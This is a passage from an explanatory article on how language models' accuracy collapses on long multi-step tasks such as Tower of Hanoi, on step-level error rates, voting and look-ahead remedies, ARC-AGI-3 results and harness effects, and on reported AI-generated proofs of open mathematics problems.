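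The objection about River Crossing is correct, and in their revised paper Shojaee and colleagues dropped the cases with six or more pairs, as well as towers of more than 12 disks. But the collapse remains, because most models already failed at River Crossing with three pairs and at Tower of Hanoi with about eight disks, where the full list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the token limit, and suggests that the models misjudged how much they could write. But that can't explain why their first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks.

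The program test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the solution to Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise that a model could write from memory. Still, the test shows that these models can produce the method and failed at carrying it out by hand. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treats the Apple results as a serious blow to language models but concedes that many people also go wrong with eight disks.

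### How a constant error rate produces a collapse

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, and one wrong move spoils the solution. It then solves a tower of n disks with probability

p^(2^n − 1)

This is the p^L of the metric argument, except that L roughly doubles with every disk.

| Disks | Moves | p = 99% | p = 99.9% | p = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
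| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

With 99.9% accuracy per move, the model solves most 8-disk towers but fails nearly all 12-disk ones, even though its accuracy on each move is the same. A sharp collapse in the share of puzzles solved therefore does not prove that the model has stopped reasoning.

One published result fits this well. DeepSeek-R1 solved the 8-disk tower 18.2% of the time and never solved the 9-disk tower. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the success rate, so the expected rate for 9 disks is about 3.3% (0.182²). At that rate, a model would fail all 25 of 25 attempts 43% of the time, so the fall to zero needs no special explanation.

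A constant error rate per move doesn't explain other results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 5-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. If half of its attempts at eight disks had gone wrong by move 40, the same error rate would let it solve the 5-disk tower only 58% of the time, so it seems to make more mistakes per move on larger towers. River Crossing is a clearer exception. To fail 95% of the time on an 11-move solution, a model would have to get about one move in four wrong, which is far worse than anything it did in Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models have seen few worked examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. If so, familiarity with a puzzle matters at least as much as the length of its solution.

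They also tried to rule out random slips by running R1 at temperature zero, so it always chose the most likely token. It still collapsed, and slightly earlier. This shows that random sampling isn't the main cause, but errors on individual moves could still be. There is only one 8-disk tower, so at temperature zero R1 gives essentially the same answer every time, and if it reliably gets a single move wrong, its score is zero.

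### Step accuracy and task length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the same formula around to ask how long a task a model can complete. If every step succeeds with probability p and the model never corrects a mistake, it completes a task of H steps with probability s when

H = ln s / ln p

They mostly use s = 0.5, the cutoff that the evaluation organisation METR uses for its time horizons. The length is then about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest manageable task ten times as long. Progress on short questions can therefore look slow while the length of task a model can finish grows quickly.

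To test execution separately from planning, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number to each of many five-letter words. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. When they answered without thinking first, all but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time. Yet for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of still being right fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

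The models evidently got worse as they went along. Two possible causes are the growing length of the conversation and what the researchers call self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. The researchers separated the two by editing the conversation history. When they replaced all the earlier answers with correct ones, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the models were at that turn. Increasing model size reduced the effect of length but not the effect of earlier errors.

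A likely explanation is that these models have learned to continue a text in the most probable way. On a page of sums, the next answer is more likely to be wrong if the page already has many mistakes than if it has none. The same tendency lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which is useful when the examples are right.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, which were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct answers. Reinforcement learning may be responsible, since it rewards a correct result regardless of how the text began. But these models also aren't given their earlier chains of thought, and their new chains of thought didn't refer back to their previous answers. Removing the history from ordinary models also helped, so the experiment doesn't show that the training made the difference.

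Thinking also let models do far more in one turn. The researchers looked for the largest number of words whose values a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without any written reasoning, none of the models they tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, managed more than six. With thinking, these were the results:

| Model | Steps in one turn | Equivalent error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
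| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in about 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in about 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in about 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in about 540 |

The right-hand column assumes a constant error rate and no corrections, so a model that checks its work could be making more mistakes than the column shows. Addition is also an easy case because a model can split a long sum into parts and do them in any order, whereas each move in Tower of Hanoi depends on the one before.

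### One move at a time

Splitting the work into stages, which should help if long outputs are the problem, did not remove the collapse that the Apple group had found in the Hanoi test. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a repeat of the test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through the puzzle in smaller stages. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, this worked reasonably well up to seven disks and broke down at eight.

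*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that divided the work even further and solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system called the model separately for each move and took a vote among its answers, accepting the first to get a set number of votes ahead. A model that wrote out the whole solution unaided would need an error rate below about one in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of making no mistakes.

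Such votes are powerful if a single answer is usually right. Suppose there is one right and one wrong answer, and voting stops when either leads by three. If each vote is right with probability p, the right answer wins with probability

p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

| Chance that one answer is right | Chance that the vote is right |
|---|---|
| 92% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 77% |
| 40% | 23% |

Majority voting over repeated answers can make a model nearly perfect if it is usually right, but it makes errors more likely if the model is usually wrong. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found both cases when they gave models the solution strategy and asked for one move at a time. In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% on every move. In Checker Jumping, it was close to zero on most moves but above 50% on a few. GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort showed the same pattern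 on larger boards.

On the difficult moves, the models usually chose correctly but then wrote down the new board incorrectly, because they lost count in a long row of identical checkers. o4-mini tended to leave out a checker, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Numbering the checkers might well help, but Pushkin and Abbé have not tested this.

Their own remedy, LEAD, is to let the model look ahead. If several answers for the next move agree, the system accepts the move. If they don't, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before, and the system takes a vote on what those sequences say about the disputed move. On one board, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right only half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two moves earlier. These are the success rates for GPT-5.2 on whole puzzles:

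| Checkers of each colour | Single moves with voting | With LEAD |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 0% | 80% |

The middle column is hard to reconcile with a general limit on complexity, because a model that has reached its limit at 15 checkers shouldn't succeed nearly every time at 16. One difficult position on the board is enough to make an otherwise reliable model fail. LEAD remedies this, but at 15 checkers it used about 18 times as many tokens as asking once for each move.

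Researchers still find that accuracy collapses on harder problems when newer models work unaided. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle, such as Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy was high on easy versions, then dropped abruptly as difficulty increased, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

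They interpret an abrupt drop as a sign of pattern matching, arguing that a model with a genuine method would get worse gradually. But their paper gives the formula p^L for several of the puzzles, which produces an abrupt drop from a constant error rate. The study also has careless mistakes. Its worked example of a valid solution, measuring 4 litres with jugs of 3 and 5, stops one pour too early, and the program that checks Checker Jumping accepts jumps over a checker of the same colour, which the rules forbid. The collapse is probably real, since others have found it too, but the study adds little to the argument about its cause.

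### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

Shojaee and colleagues also looked at the solutions Claude tried in its chains of thought. On easy puzzles, it often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it went through wrong solutions before finding the right one late. On the hardest puzzles, it found no right solution and often stuck with an early mistake. Extra thinking therefore helped only on medium puzzles.

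*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports a search for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models' answers worse. Models stay accurate on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks however long they reason, so the researchers built five tasks to produce the effect. They counted a drop in accuracy only if it exceeded 2% and the margins of error didn't overlap.

The researchers also tested tasks from an earlier competition to find cases where larger models do worse than small ones. Longer thinking did little harm on these tasks, so the failures linked to longer thinking and those linked to model size seem to have different causes. The five new tasks were designed to make longer thinking harmful, so they show that the effect exists but provide little evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

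A fair test of this harm has to vary how long a model thinks about the same questions. Comparing long answers with short ones wouldn't reveal it, because harder problems lead to longer thinking and more mistakes, just as they led to more changes of plan.

### Does training on mathematics help elsewhere?

Much of the training of reasoning models is in mathematics, because its answers are easy to check. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) examines whether the benefits spread to other subjects, using tests of more than 20 open-weight models that had done well on recent mathematics benchmarks. The tests covered both other kinds of reasoning, such as science questions, coding and planning, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions. A "transferability index" measured how far each model's gains in mathematics carried over. Only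 some of the models also did better in other areas.

It is hard to tell why from such a comparison, because the models differ in size, starting point and training. Results from smaller experiments are just as mixed. The mathematics training that Wen and colleagues studied didn't help on Minerva, while the GRPO training in Karan and Du's comparison, also on mathematics alone, greatly improved programming scores. But lowering the temperature of the model without GRPO training improved those scores almost as much. Much of the gain may therefore have come from making the model less erratic, which helps in any subject, and little from what it learned about reasoning.

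### Unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI

The ARC Prize Foundation runs the ARC-AGI tests, whose puzzles are meant to be unfamiliar to everyone, unlike the well-known Tower of Hanoi. In the original 2019 version, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Most people can manage this, but language models could not for years, until OpenAI's o3 scored about 88% in December 2024.

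The foundation responded with harder tests. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, contrasts scores above 90% in many subjects of the MMLU exam with scores below 20% on ARC-AGI-2, and concludes that broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems are separate challenges. The ARC-AGI-2 scores came from models that were already old when the survey appeared. The gap is also weak evidence of two separate abilities, because it is closing so quickly.

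ARC-AGI-3, released in the same month, changed the format. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, the first two versions tested reasoning about a fixed problem, while the third requires exploration, memory and working out the goal. The model plays small turn-based games without instructions, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people, not only on how many games it finishes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives overfitting as one reason for the change, because developers can train on material aimed directly at a fixed test, even a carefully built one.

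Human players can solve every game. Models could do almost nothing at first, and the best score in the paper's April revision was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports on 160 runs by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also scored below 1%.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed in different ways, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Opus tended to settle confidently on a wrong theory of the game and act on it. GPT-5.5 generated more ideas, including correct ones, but didn't stick to them. In one game it identified that the objects were mirroring each other, then suggested the game might be Tetris, Frogger or Pong. Reinforcement learning strengthens the habits of checking and changing course in mathematics, but these don't help much if a model can't tell which theory to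 keep.

Within months, these results were out of date. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), the foundation gives that model 97.5% on the original test and 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it reports two scores for the same model on the same day:

| Software around GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| Standard harness, the same for every company's models | 62.7% |
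| Provider Adapter harness, with OpenAI's own features for managing context | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that shows the model each state of the game and carries out the actions it chooses. Managing context means deciding what to keep from earlier turns in the model's input. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The 37-point difference comes from the surrounding software, not from progress over time or the model's parameters. As in Checker Jumping, how that software divides the work and keeps track of it can determine whether a model succeeds.

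Even the lower figure is far higher than the 0.50% of five months earlier, and it is strong evidence against the view that reasoning models can handle only familiar kinds of problem. The cause of the improvement is less clear. OpenAI may have trained the model on many similar games, in which case the kind of task was familiar even though these particular games were new.

### Research mathematics

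An open problem in mathematics should be the best test of unfamiliar reasoning, provided nobody has already written down a solution, which can be hard to confirm. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

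A year later, the claims are far larger and come with proofs. In September 2026, OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million prize question about the equations of fluid motion. The model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. On 6 October, the company published 722 manuscripts, which it groups into 372 families of results.

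OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family covers one solved problem, the success rate would be about 9%. The true rate could be higher or lower, because one family may cover several problems, OpenAI left out lesser results, and some proofs may be wrong.

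A long proof, like a long list of Hanoi moves, fails if one step is wrong. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them and revised 14 others. Those 17 are about 2% of the total, but this is not an estimate of the error rate, because the problems were found within a day and mathematicians can have read only a small part of the collection in that time.

According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A slip such as a wrong sign is very unlikely in these proofs, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. OpenAI acknowledges that the proofs without a Lean version may contain errors.

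News reports differ on whether outside experts have confirmed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed them. International Business Times reports that the group described the collection as including solutions to "hundreds" of open questions but has not endorsed the findings. The second account is more plausible because nobody could have checked 722 manuscripts so quickly.

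They are also hard to read. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

How the model found the proofs is even less certain than whether they are right. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it has not released the prompts or the model. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that such claims should count as unverified until others can reproduce them. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies.

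Lean checks whether a proof is valid, not where its ideas came from, so it can't settle questions of this kind. It also would not have caught the mistake of October 2025, because the solutions GPT-5 found could have been entirely correct and still have been other people's work.
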